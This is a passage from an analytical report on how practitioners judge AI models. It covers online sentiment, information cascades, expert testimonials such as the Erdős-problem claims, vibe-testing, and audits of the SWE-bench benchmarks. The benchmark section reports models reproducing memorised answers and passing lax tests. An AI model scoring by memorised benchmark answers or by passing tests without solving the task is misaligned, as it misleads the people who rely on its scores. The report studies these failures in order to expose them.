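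A release can also change who is posting. Posts about DeepSeek's models rose from 119 in the 25 days before its R1 model came out to 2,253 in the 25 days after, and the share that were negative rose by 16 percentage points. Many of the newcomers complained about errors and downtime, because the company's servers couldn't keep up with demand. This was a real reliability problem for anyone using the service, but it is weak evidence of how often R1's answers were right.

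Rahimzadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistical tests treat posts as independent, although the same users post repeatedly and discussions come in bursts. Some users had already decided that models would get worse. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, one poster advised others to save screenshots as proof for when the company quietly made it worse.

### Information cascades

When people take their opinions from one another, a large group can end up with no more information than a small one. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 30 years of economic theory on this, including cases in which a group stops learning altogether.

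Suppose a new assistant is good at writing database queries, and the developers at a company decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each developer initially thought it equally likely to be good or bad, then tried it briefly and formed an impression that has a 70% chance of being right. They can see what earlier colleagues decided but not what those colleagues experienced, and anyone who is undecided goes with their own impression.

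1. The first developer follows their own impression, so everyone can infer what it was.
2. The second developer does the same. If their impression matches the first developer's choice, the decision is easy. If it doesn't, the evidence is tied and they go with their own impression. Either way, their choice also reveals what they experienced.
3. If the first two both rejected the assistant, the third developer knows of two bad impressions. Even if their own was good, the evidence is two to one against, so they reject it too.
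4. The fourth developer learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have rejected the assistant in any case. The fourth therefore faces the same two bad impressions and also rejects it, as does everyone after them.

This is a wrong cascade. The chance that the first two impressions are both wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and the chance that both are right is 49%. In the other 42% of cases they cancel out, and the third developer starts again as if they were the first. Sooner or later two in a row will agree, so the overall chance of a wrong cascade is

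0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%

Everyone in this example is reasoning sensibly. Given what they know, a third developer with a good impression is right to think there is a 70% chance that the assistant is bad. The problem is that nobody else learns of their good impression.

If the developers instead wrote down their impressions privately and then took a majority vote, larger groups would be wrong less often. With five people, the majority would be wrong about 16% of the time, about the same as in a cascade of a thousand developers who copy each other. With 11 people it would be wrong about 8% of the time, and with 25 people less than 2%.

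Wrong cascades are easier to break than their size suggests. The 2021 version of *Information Cascades and Social Learning* calls them fragile because everyone knows that they rest on very little evidence. If someone publishes one favorable test of the assistant, no more accurate than anybody else's impression, the next developer with a favorable impression has two pieces of evidence for the assistant and two against, and will adopt it. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) proves that a group can also recover if people occasionally follow their own information. The group still eventually learns the truth if the chance of this shrinks at a suitable rate as the line grows, so that the hundredth person does so a tenth as often as the tenth.

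A post that describes what happened, such as "I gave it 20 queries and it got 17 right," is more useful than a verdict such as "It's great, we've switched." The description adds evidence to what others have seen, while the verdict may only repeat what the writer heard from someone else.

Unlike in the example, people in real communities can explain their reasons on forums, and they can change their minds after using a tool for longer. Because longer use can change minds, mistaken rejection probably lasts longer than mistaken adoption. Developers who adopt a bad assistant will see at least its obvious failures, while those who reject a good one stop using it and learn nothing more about it.

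### Can a group share too much?

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that sharing the evidence itself can also make a group settle too early. He simulated scientists choosing between a familiar method and a new one that might be slightly better. Each scientist used whichever method currently looked better and shared the results with some or all of the others. Groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed fastest, but they settled on the worse method more often than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results.

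As a simplified example, suppose a familiar tool works 50% of the time and a new one 60%. Ten developers each try the new tool on five tasks, and drop it if it works on fewer than half of them. If they keep their results to themselves, each has a 32% chance of dropping it, so about three of them will. The chance that all ten do is about 1 in 100,000. The others keep using it and can later show their colleagues that it works.

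If the ten developers pool their results from the start, they have 50 trials between them and are much less likely to be misled. But there is still about a 6% chance that the new tool works in fewer than half of these trials. In that case all ten drop it, and nobody is left to discover the mistake. Pooling helps the typical developer straight away, but it also means there is no stubborn or badly informed minority who would have kept testing.

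Other researchers have questioned how general this result is. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the numbers in such simulations and found that less communication helped only when the problem was hard, for example because the two methods were almost equally good or each scientist collected little data. Likewise, in the example above, if each developer tries 20 tasks instead of five, the chance that they all wrongly drop the tool falls from 6% to about 0.2%. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (Frey and Šešelja, 2020) changed some assumptions about how scientists interact and choose theories, and concluded that the effect of communication depends heavily on context.

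These objections make it hard to recommend that practitioners talk to each other less. A team could get most of the benefit more simply by having a few people keep testing a tool after everyone else has given up on it. With AI this may happen anyway, because each new release gives people a reason to try again.

### When a community misjudges its own opinion

A belief can also seem shared when it isn't. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. The survey asked them whether they agreed with various statements and how many of their fellow researchers they expected to agree.

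Respondents' largest error was about scaling, which means making models bigger and training them on more data. On average, they predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues thought the field focused too much on benchmark scores, predicting 65% when the figure was 88%. They came close on whether a model trained only on text could understand language, predicting that 49% would agree when 51% did.

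| Statement | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem | 47% | 17% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| The field should draw more on related sciences | 53% | 82% |
| A text-only model could understand language | 49% | 51% |

Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers get a distorted picture of their field because they mostly talk to people like themselves and because prominent voices carry further on social media. Enthusiasts for scaling may simply have been louder than their numbers justified. (A later section considers how much weight experts' public statements deserve.)

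Random guessing may explain some of the gap. Respondents chose from five ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints, so people who guessed at random would produce an average of about 50%. The predictions of 47% for scaling and 53% for related sciences might therefore mean that many respondents were unsure, rather than that they firmly believed half the field agreed. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the benchmark result, because most respondents seem to have known which side was in the majority and still underestimated its size.

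The sample was also small and unrepresentative. The 327 respondents who met the criteria were about 5% of the active researchers the survey was meant to cover. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional association. Twitter was where 37% of respondents had heard about the survey. All of them answered before ChatGPT came out, so the results are a poor guide to what researchers think now. The survey also measured only what researchers believed about scaling, so it can't show whether scaling would work.

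Even so, a mistaken belief about what others think can reinforce itself. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids a topic because they think, perhaps wrongly, that their colleagues don't value it. A programmer who believes that the whole team trusts the coding assistant may likewise keep quiet about its mistakes, and the others may take that silence for agreement. In the survey, the 5% of respondents who were completely confident in their predictions were off by 20.9 points on average, slightly more than any other group, so asking people how confident they were would not have revealed the problem.

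## When should practitioners believe an expert's testimonial?

Practitioners who can't test a model thoroughly often turn to an expert, who may offer a testimonial. This is a public statement of how well a tool worked for the expert, meant as evidence for others. Another expert often says the opposite.

Suppose a small company has to move its customer records to a new database. One well-known engineer writes that an AI assistant did the same job without a mistake. Another writes that nobody should let an assistant near a database. The company's only programmer has never moved a database and can't tell from the technical details who is right.

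In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether novices can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming experts themselves. He calls this the novice/2-expert problem and lists five kinds of evidence novices might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and third-party appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records.

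### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

The programmer can't check most of the technical claims but can watch how the two engineers argue. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, Goldman treats this as inconclusive evidence that the first knows more. Quick, polished replies are weaker evidence, because a skilled debater can give them without knowing the subject. With AI tools, some of the best objections are simple enough for anyone to raise. For example, the programmer can ask an engineer how they checked that no records had gone missing, and see whether they can answer.

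Agreement from other experts can mean much less than it seems to. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Suppose the programmer starts out thinking that the assistant is equally likely to be good or bad at this job, and that the first engineer would praise a good assistant 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. Praise is then twice as likely if the assistant is good, so the programmer should now believe that it is good with a probability of 67%. A second opinion multiplies the odds by a further factor:

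P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) / P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false)

If the second engineer tests the assistant independently and is as good a judge as the first, this factor is also two, and the probability rises to 80%. If the second engineer instead reposts 60% of the first one's praise, whether or not it is true, the factor is 0.6/0.6, or one, and the probability stays at 67% no matter how many more people repost in the same way.

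Credentials show that other experts consider someone competent in a particular field. A testimonial about AI usually involves two fields: AI itself and the field in which the model is used. A researcher who builds language models may know little about contract law, while a lawyer can judge a draft contract without knowing how the model produced it. Practitioners are therefore often qualified to judge a model's output even when they are novices about the model itself.

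To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. People who sell an AI tool, own shares in its maker or teach courses about it have similar reasons to praise it, and some critics have a reputation or a job to protect. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what novices should do when all the available experts may be biased, which is common with AI.

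Practitioners can look for statements that go against the speaker's interest. Suppose an employee of an AI company would praise a good product 95% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, and would otherwise criticize it. A programmer who starts out 50% confident that the product is good should become only 54% confident after hearing praise. Criticism is four times as likely if the product is bad, so it should lower the programmer's confidence from 50% to 20%.

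Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can't predict an eclipse but can see whether one happens on the day an astronomer named. Similarly, the programmer could look up what each engineer said about earlier assistants and how those assistants turned out. This takes work, and most testimonials are too vague to check.

*Experts* reaches a mixed conclusion about whether novices can reliably improve their judgements by assessing the people who testify, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. Users of AI tools can test an expert's claim themselves, which jurors and patients usually can't do. For example, the programmer can have the assistant move a copy of the database and then count the records.

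### The certainty trough

How confident people are in a technology may depend on how close they are to it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called one such pattern the certainty trough in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, and returned to it in *The Certainty Trough* (1998). The people who build and test a technology know its weaknesses, so they are fairly uncertain about it. Committed users, who see the finished product and the official figures, are the least uncertain. Outsiders, including those who back a rival technology, are very uncertain. The trough is the dip at the committed users on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the builders.

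If AI follows this pattern, a model's developers should doubt it more than its loyal users do, and people who avoid it should doubt it most. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, far fewer respondents believed in the power of scaling than their colleagues expected, which fits the idea that people close to the work have doubts. But one of the Copilot users described earlier trusted the tool while expecting its suggestions to fail.

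The trough may also be shallower for AI. Nobody had ever fired a nuclear missile in a war, so the people who relied on missiles had to take their accuracy on trust, but someone who uses a coding assistant every day sees many of its failures. Developers may know little about how their model performs in a particular trade. In the two cases that follow, the overconfident statements came from a pioneer of the technology and an executive of the company that built the model.

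### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that the argument seemed compelling because neural networks had just done very well with diagnostic images. Two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage and didn't object. Their silence was only weak evidence that Hinton was right, because they shared his expertise and none of the three was a radiologist.

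By the time Hinton's longer deadline passed in 2026, the profession had grown instead. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expected the supply of radiologists to grow by another 26% over 30 years. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, which would be surprising in a dying occupation.

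In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that the 2016 statement had been too broad and had been about image analysis alone. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton considered it wrong on timing but not on direction. That defence is hard to test, because almost any forecast without a date can still come true. Hinton now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, with AI making radiologists more efficient and accurate.

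Hinton's original statement combined a forecast about software, an assumption about what radiologists do, and advice about training radiologists. Staff numbers don't measure how accurately AI reads scans, so they don't refute the forecast about software, but they do show that the conclusion about jobs was wrong. The labour economist David Autor, quoted in New Savanna (2025), points out that radiologists do much more than read scans. Hinton's expertise was in neural networks, but his advice depended just as much on knowing how a hospital works.

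The testimonial was also a forecast, and expertise may help less with forecasts. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same biases. Experts have also misjudged how much AI would speed up programmers, as a later section describes. A testimonial about what a tool did last week is more reliable, but it can also be wrong, as the next case shows.

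### Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions across more than 1,000 papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which labels each one "open" or "solved". In October 2025 another mathematician, Mark Sellke, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, all "open for decades". Weil later deleted his post, but eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* preserves its wording.

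Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature well and found such papers, but it had not proved anything new.

The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers had repeated Weil's claim, but they worked for the same company and apparently hadn't checked the problems' history themselves. Under Goldman's analysis, their agreement would count for almost nothing. The certainty trough fits this case better if the technology is the website, because Bloom had built it and knew how uncertain its labels were, while Weil trusted them.

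Some of the criticism went too far in the other direction. The model had found solutions that the site's own curator had missed, which is useful, but Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and passed them off as its own. It was also easy to misread the episode as evidence that AI couldn't solve open problems.

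That conclusion would have been out of date within three months. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two hobbyists in their early twenties, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977, so Barreto had made much the same mistake as Weil. By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one. They used a separate AI tool to verify the proof's logic.

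In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old claim about points in a plane. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to a top journal, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation." In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

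Bloom's assessment changed with the evidence. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Bloom's earlier criticism that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. But they call the solutions to three famous problems, including unit distance, a "watershed moment". Bloom was right about those ten problems in October 2025, and he was also right in 2026 that models had become much better.

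Other experts have changed their minds as quickly. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI in December 2025 as useful mainly for writing and transcription, but by August 2026 he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has both complained about AI-written bug reports and praised bugs that AI found. Someone who leaves out the dates could quote such experts in support of either side.

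### What an informative testimonial includes

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, rewrites the claim that AI can do mathematics as a template: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank, and two people can argue for hours about whether "AI can do maths" because they have filled in the blanks differently. Tao adds that much of the public evidence leaves the blanks unfilled, since people announce successes and keep failures to themselves.

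The number of attempts is the easiest missing detail to overlook. If a tool succeeds on 5% of attempts, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success to write about. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Even when a report includes the denominator, the count of successes needs checking. A Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the nine were formal statements covering seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of those problems.

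A year after Weil's post, OpenAI released a large batch of new results and gave far more information about them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted what the release contained in *On mass-produced math*.

| What a reader needs to know | Weil's post, October 2025 | OpenAI's release, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Found solutions", which could mean proving or looking up | New results on open problems, with papers |
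| Model | GPT-5 | An unnamed internal model |
| Attempts | Not stated | 372 results from about 4,000 problems |
| Checking | Apparently relied on the website's "open" label | Complete computer-checked proofs for 42% of results |
| Financial interest | OpenAI executive | OpenAI |

The financial interest was the same both times, so it can't explain why one claim collapsed and the other was largely sound. The difference was that outsiders could check the second claim. They soon did, and by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Knowing the denominator also helps, since 372 out of 4,000 is about 9%, and only 63% of the 372 were full solutions. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, and nobody outside the company could try the model.

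The same model can give very different results depending on the prompt. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they made the problem seem easier than it was. A mathematician who had told the model the truth might have honestly reported that it was useless. The harness, which is the software around a model, can matter as much as the prompt. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems with unpublished solutions, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems on its own, for a total of $36. A harness built on the same model solved nine, for $1,888.

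### Do experts notice changes before studies do?

A practitioner who ignored all testimonials until someone had run a controlled study would often be late. Barreto and Price suspected in December 2025 that the newest models could solve Erdős problems, and had their first new result within weeks. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of 68 especially hard Erdős problems arrived the following September, months after the unit distance result. In its first round, the best model solved 3% of them and the other four solved none. That score gave little warning of what came next. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in OpenAI's October release, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records. (The benchmark allows each model one attempt per problem and $300, so it was never meant to show the most that AI could do.)

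Experts also notice things that a score leaves out, such as a model combining ideas in ways that impress the people who developed them. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) gathered mathematicians' responses within days of the October release. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

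Controlled tests can be quick, though. First Proof tested five systems between 2 and 5 October 2026, had 30 experts grade the anonymised answers, and published everything on 14 October, including the failures. One system, built on a model that anyone can download, made major errors in every answer it submitted. Mathematicians who had seen only OpenAI's results could easily have expected too much of that system.

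Noticing a change is also easier than predicting its consequences. Hinton correctly observed in 2016 that neural networks had become much better at reading images, but he was wrong about what this would do to radiologists' jobs. When a new model astonishes a respected colleague, that is a good reason to try it on a task the old one failed, and to keep checking the results.

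## How do practitioners test models, and are formal benchmarks better?

Vibe-testing means judging a model informally by trying one's own prompts and tasks on it. A simple form is to try a new model on a task that the old one failed. Benchmarks are the formal alternative and look more objective, but in 2026 auditors found that two of the best-known coding benchmarks contained many broken tasks.

### What vibe-testers do

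Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers about how they choose between models. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, most often by giving it tasks from their own work or by comparing two models' answers side by side. When judging the answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted into their work.

The survey also found that 86% of the volunteers had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. We can't tell from this whether the users or the benchmarks were right, or whether the models felt better or worse than expected. The volunteers were far from typical. They came from sites such as X and Reddit, 92% used AI every day, and almost half were AI specialists.

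The researchers collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They chose these for variety, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common any habit is. They concluded that vibe-testers personalise both what they ask and how they judge the answer. For example, one reviewer asked for a cooking analogy to explain something to a non-technical audience, and cared about how clear and familiar the explanation felt. Someone else could give both models the same prompt, agree that both answers were correct, and prefer the one the reviewer didn't.

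### An experiment that reversed the winner

Itzhak and colleagues then automated this process to see whether personalising a test could change its result. They described four imaginary users, from a beginner student to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote benchmark problems as each user might have asked them, for instance with a request for clear explanations. Two models answered, and other language models judged the answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won automatically. Otherwise, the judges compared qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's work, giving more weight to those the user cared about more.

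One comparison tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a weaker OpenAI model, on 100 short Python exercises. Both models are now out of date. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won. The neutral rewording changed the problem's text without adding anything about the user.

| Simulated user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Personalised problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
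| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code at length. The judges therefore preferred GPT-OSS-20B, the weaker model, for beginners, but only when the prompt didn't say that a beginner was asking. A real beginner who pasted in only the exercise might well have preferred it too.

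Code correctness explains little of the reversal. GPT-5.1 would have won automatically whenever it alone solved a problem, so its 1% win rate for the intermediate learner means it was almost never the only model to solve one of the original problems. The judges were mostly choosing between two answers that both passed or both failed. Whether this counts as a difference in reliability depends on what the user needs. Someone who can't use code without an explanation may reasonably call a bare solution a failure, but a developer who only wants working code would not.

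The evidence is weakest for the personalised problems. Six graduate students compared some of the answers themselves, and on the original problems they agreed with the judges 89% of the time. But they saw only eight comparisons with personalised problems, and agreement there was low. The reversal could partly reflect the judges' own tastes. GPT-5.1 had also rewritten the problems, and it and GPT-OSS-20B were two of the three judges in their own contest. (The results were mostly similar when a model from another company did the rewriting.)

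*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that replacing a model judge with a larger or newer model did not consistently improve reliability, and warned that a judge can appear reliable because of how researchers set up the test. Itzhak and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept and have tested it only on single coding requests, where correctness is unusually easy to check.

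### Why product teams struggle to use their results

People who build products on language models need to know how to improve those products as well as how often they fail. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, in fields including healthcare, law and education. Most used models supplied by other companies and added their own instructions, search tools and user interfaces. Their evaluation methods ranged from informal "vibe checks" to organising product testing across the whole company.

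The interviewees often collected evidence that something was wrong but could not turn it into an improvement. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap and attribute it to the difficulty of telling whether a failure came from the prompt, the model, or the search that supplied the model with documents.

Suppose a company's chatbot searches policy documents to answer questions about holiday leave, and 12 of 100 test answers are wrong. The search may be finding last year's policy, or the model may be misreading the right one, and each problem needs a different fix. To find out which is more common, the team could paste the correct policy into the prompt for each of the 12 questions and try again. If nine answers are now right, the search is probably the main problem. A team that skips this step may decide that "the model can't handle leave policy", and people may still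 believe this long after somebody fixes the search.

Even a successful repair can cause new failures. For example, a prompt that makes the chatbot more careful with questions about leave might make it refuse simple questions about pay. The team would have to run all 100 questions again to find out.

Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as necessary because a language model can answer the same question differently each time and some qualities have no agreed measure. They mention a team at Google that found neither yes-or-no ratings nor rating scales captured whether AI-generated podcasts were entertaining. They recommend changing how teams organise testing and propose no new metrics.

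This is a good argument for having people look at outputs, but it doesn't show that looking is enough. The interviews record what practitioners said they did, not whether teams that relied on vibe checks shipped better products. Limited resources also play a part in how teams test. The paper cites an earlier study of teams at Microsoft, a company with far more money than most. Only 36.3% of those teams had proper evaluation mechanisms, and manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort.

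### Would a maintainer accept the code?

For most of 2025, developers who wanted to judge models by a score rather than by impressions could look at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). It succeeds if the patched program passes tests that the model can't see.

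A project's maintainers, who decide which patches to merge, also care whether other people can read and maintain the code. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how far maintainers' judgments differ from test results. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and were not told which patches were written by people and which by models.

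The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had originally accepted all of them. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores (35 points without it), and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

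Many rejections were about style or the project's coding standards, but some patches broke other parts of the program, and some passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. Fussiness over final details doesn't explain the gap, because it was about the same when METR counted a patch as a success if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

METR cautions that the models had one attempt each, while a human developer normally receives comments and tries again, and that better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The reviewers also worked without their usual automatic checks. Newer models may do better. METR found some evidence that benchmark scores were rising faster than maintainers' acceptance, but not when it looked only at models that had been the best at their release.

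Someone who took a 60% score to mean that a model would fix 60% of their bugs would probably have been too optimistic about those models. A developer who distrusted the scores because AI patches kept needing more work had noticed a real problem.

### Unfair tests and memorised answers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave different reasons for abandoning the benchmark, which the company had helped create. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions.

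In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description did not include that name. A model could solve the problem correctly and still fail because it had chosen another name. In another case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three even though the task described only one.

The 59.4% is a share of the problems that were hard for o3, which were the only ones OpenAI audited. It amounts to about 82 of the full 500 problems, or 16%. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because o3 would rarely have failed them.

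METR's results don't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies checked different things. METR's maintainers reviewed a small set of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a patch they would accept. OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. A test that could do so wouldn't show up in METR's count if the patches it rejected were also bad. OpenAI also looked only at hard problems.

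OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test problems or their answers during training. The benchmark's problems and solutions are public, and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its ID number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a detail from a later version of the software, which the tests required but the task description did not mention.

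Unfair tests lower a model's score, while contamination and lenient tests raise it, so readers can't correct a score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible to solve without having seen the answers, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains might have come mainly from models memorising more of the benchmark.

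OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Within eight months, the best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reported that investigators using AI agents had counted 200 broken tasks and human engineers had counted 249. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

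To reach 80.3%, the top model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. This was possible because some of the tests were too lax to reject incomplete solutions. Some models may also have found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

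A score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model during the test. Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its harness, test environments and limits for *SWE-bench Verified* in February 2026, and scores improved significantly as a result, according to its page on the benchmark, which it now labels "Flawed". Two published scores for the same model can therefore differ because the testers used different software.

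OpenAI has an interest in how the public measures its models, but it published examples that anyone can check. These audits also show an advantage of benchmarks over vibe-tests. Outsiders can find a benchmark's mistakes because it has fixed tasks and a written scoring rule, but they can't audit a colleague's impression in the same way if the colleague kept no record of the prompts.

### Right once or right every time?

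SWE-bench Verified gives a model one chance at each problem, so it can't show whether the model would succeed again. Humanity's First Exam, the collection of easy prompts described at the start of this report, requires repeated success on closely related questions. The top five models were right at least 96% of the time on a single try, but scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when Kelly and colleagues required consistency.

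Across the 18 models in the study, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Someone who tries a prompt until it works and then posts the result would miss this gap.

Kelly and colleagues chose which skills their exam would test by looking at popular posts on X and Reddit that showed models making elementary mistakes. They then wrote new prompts and kept only those that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. This stopped the exam from being too easy, but it also made the exam over-represent failures, as forums do.

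The exam's designers have tried to avoid the problems of the coding benchmarks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that they keep 432 of the 544 prompts private so that models can't learn the answers. They are also running a public competition until 15 December 2026 for everyday questions that today's models get wrong. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture accounted for 31% of wrong attempts, and miscounting objects for 23%.

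Small changes in wording can matter in text as well. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared how often models answered a question correctly in its original wording with how often they answered every paraphrase correctly. The gap was smaller for stronger models but remained visible even for very accurate ones. Models also got some questions wrong in the original wording but right in at least one paraphrase. A vibe-tester who tries a single wording could therefore overestimate or underestimate a model.

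### Which test answers which question?

Software engineers have long tested programs for two purposes, which Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls debug testing and acceptance testing. In debug testing, engineers look for faults to fix, so they concentrate on difficult or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, they estimate how well a system will work in normal use, so their cases have to resemble normal use. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving instructor making a learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to an examiner trying to see how the learner drives on ordinary roads.

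Confusing the number of faults with how often they cause failures can lead people to worry about the wrong faults. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten over the same period. Similarly, a long list of strange mistakes by an AI model is little evidence of how often it will fail at work.

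Most vibe-tests and many benchmarks are closer to debug testing. People can still use them to answer other questions, as long as they don't treat the result as a failure rate.

| Question | A suitable test |
|---|---|
| Can the model do this at all? | A few attempts with one's own prompts |
| Which of two models do I prefer working with? | Both models on one's own tasks, ideally without knowing which is which |
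| Has a new model improved at a certain kind of task? | A benchmark with private tasks and the same harness for both models |
| Will an expert accept the output? | Blind review by experts, with human work for comparison |
| Does the model succeed every time? | Repeated runs and reworded versions of each task |
| How often will it fail in my work? | A random sample of one's own tasks, with a definition of failure set in advance |

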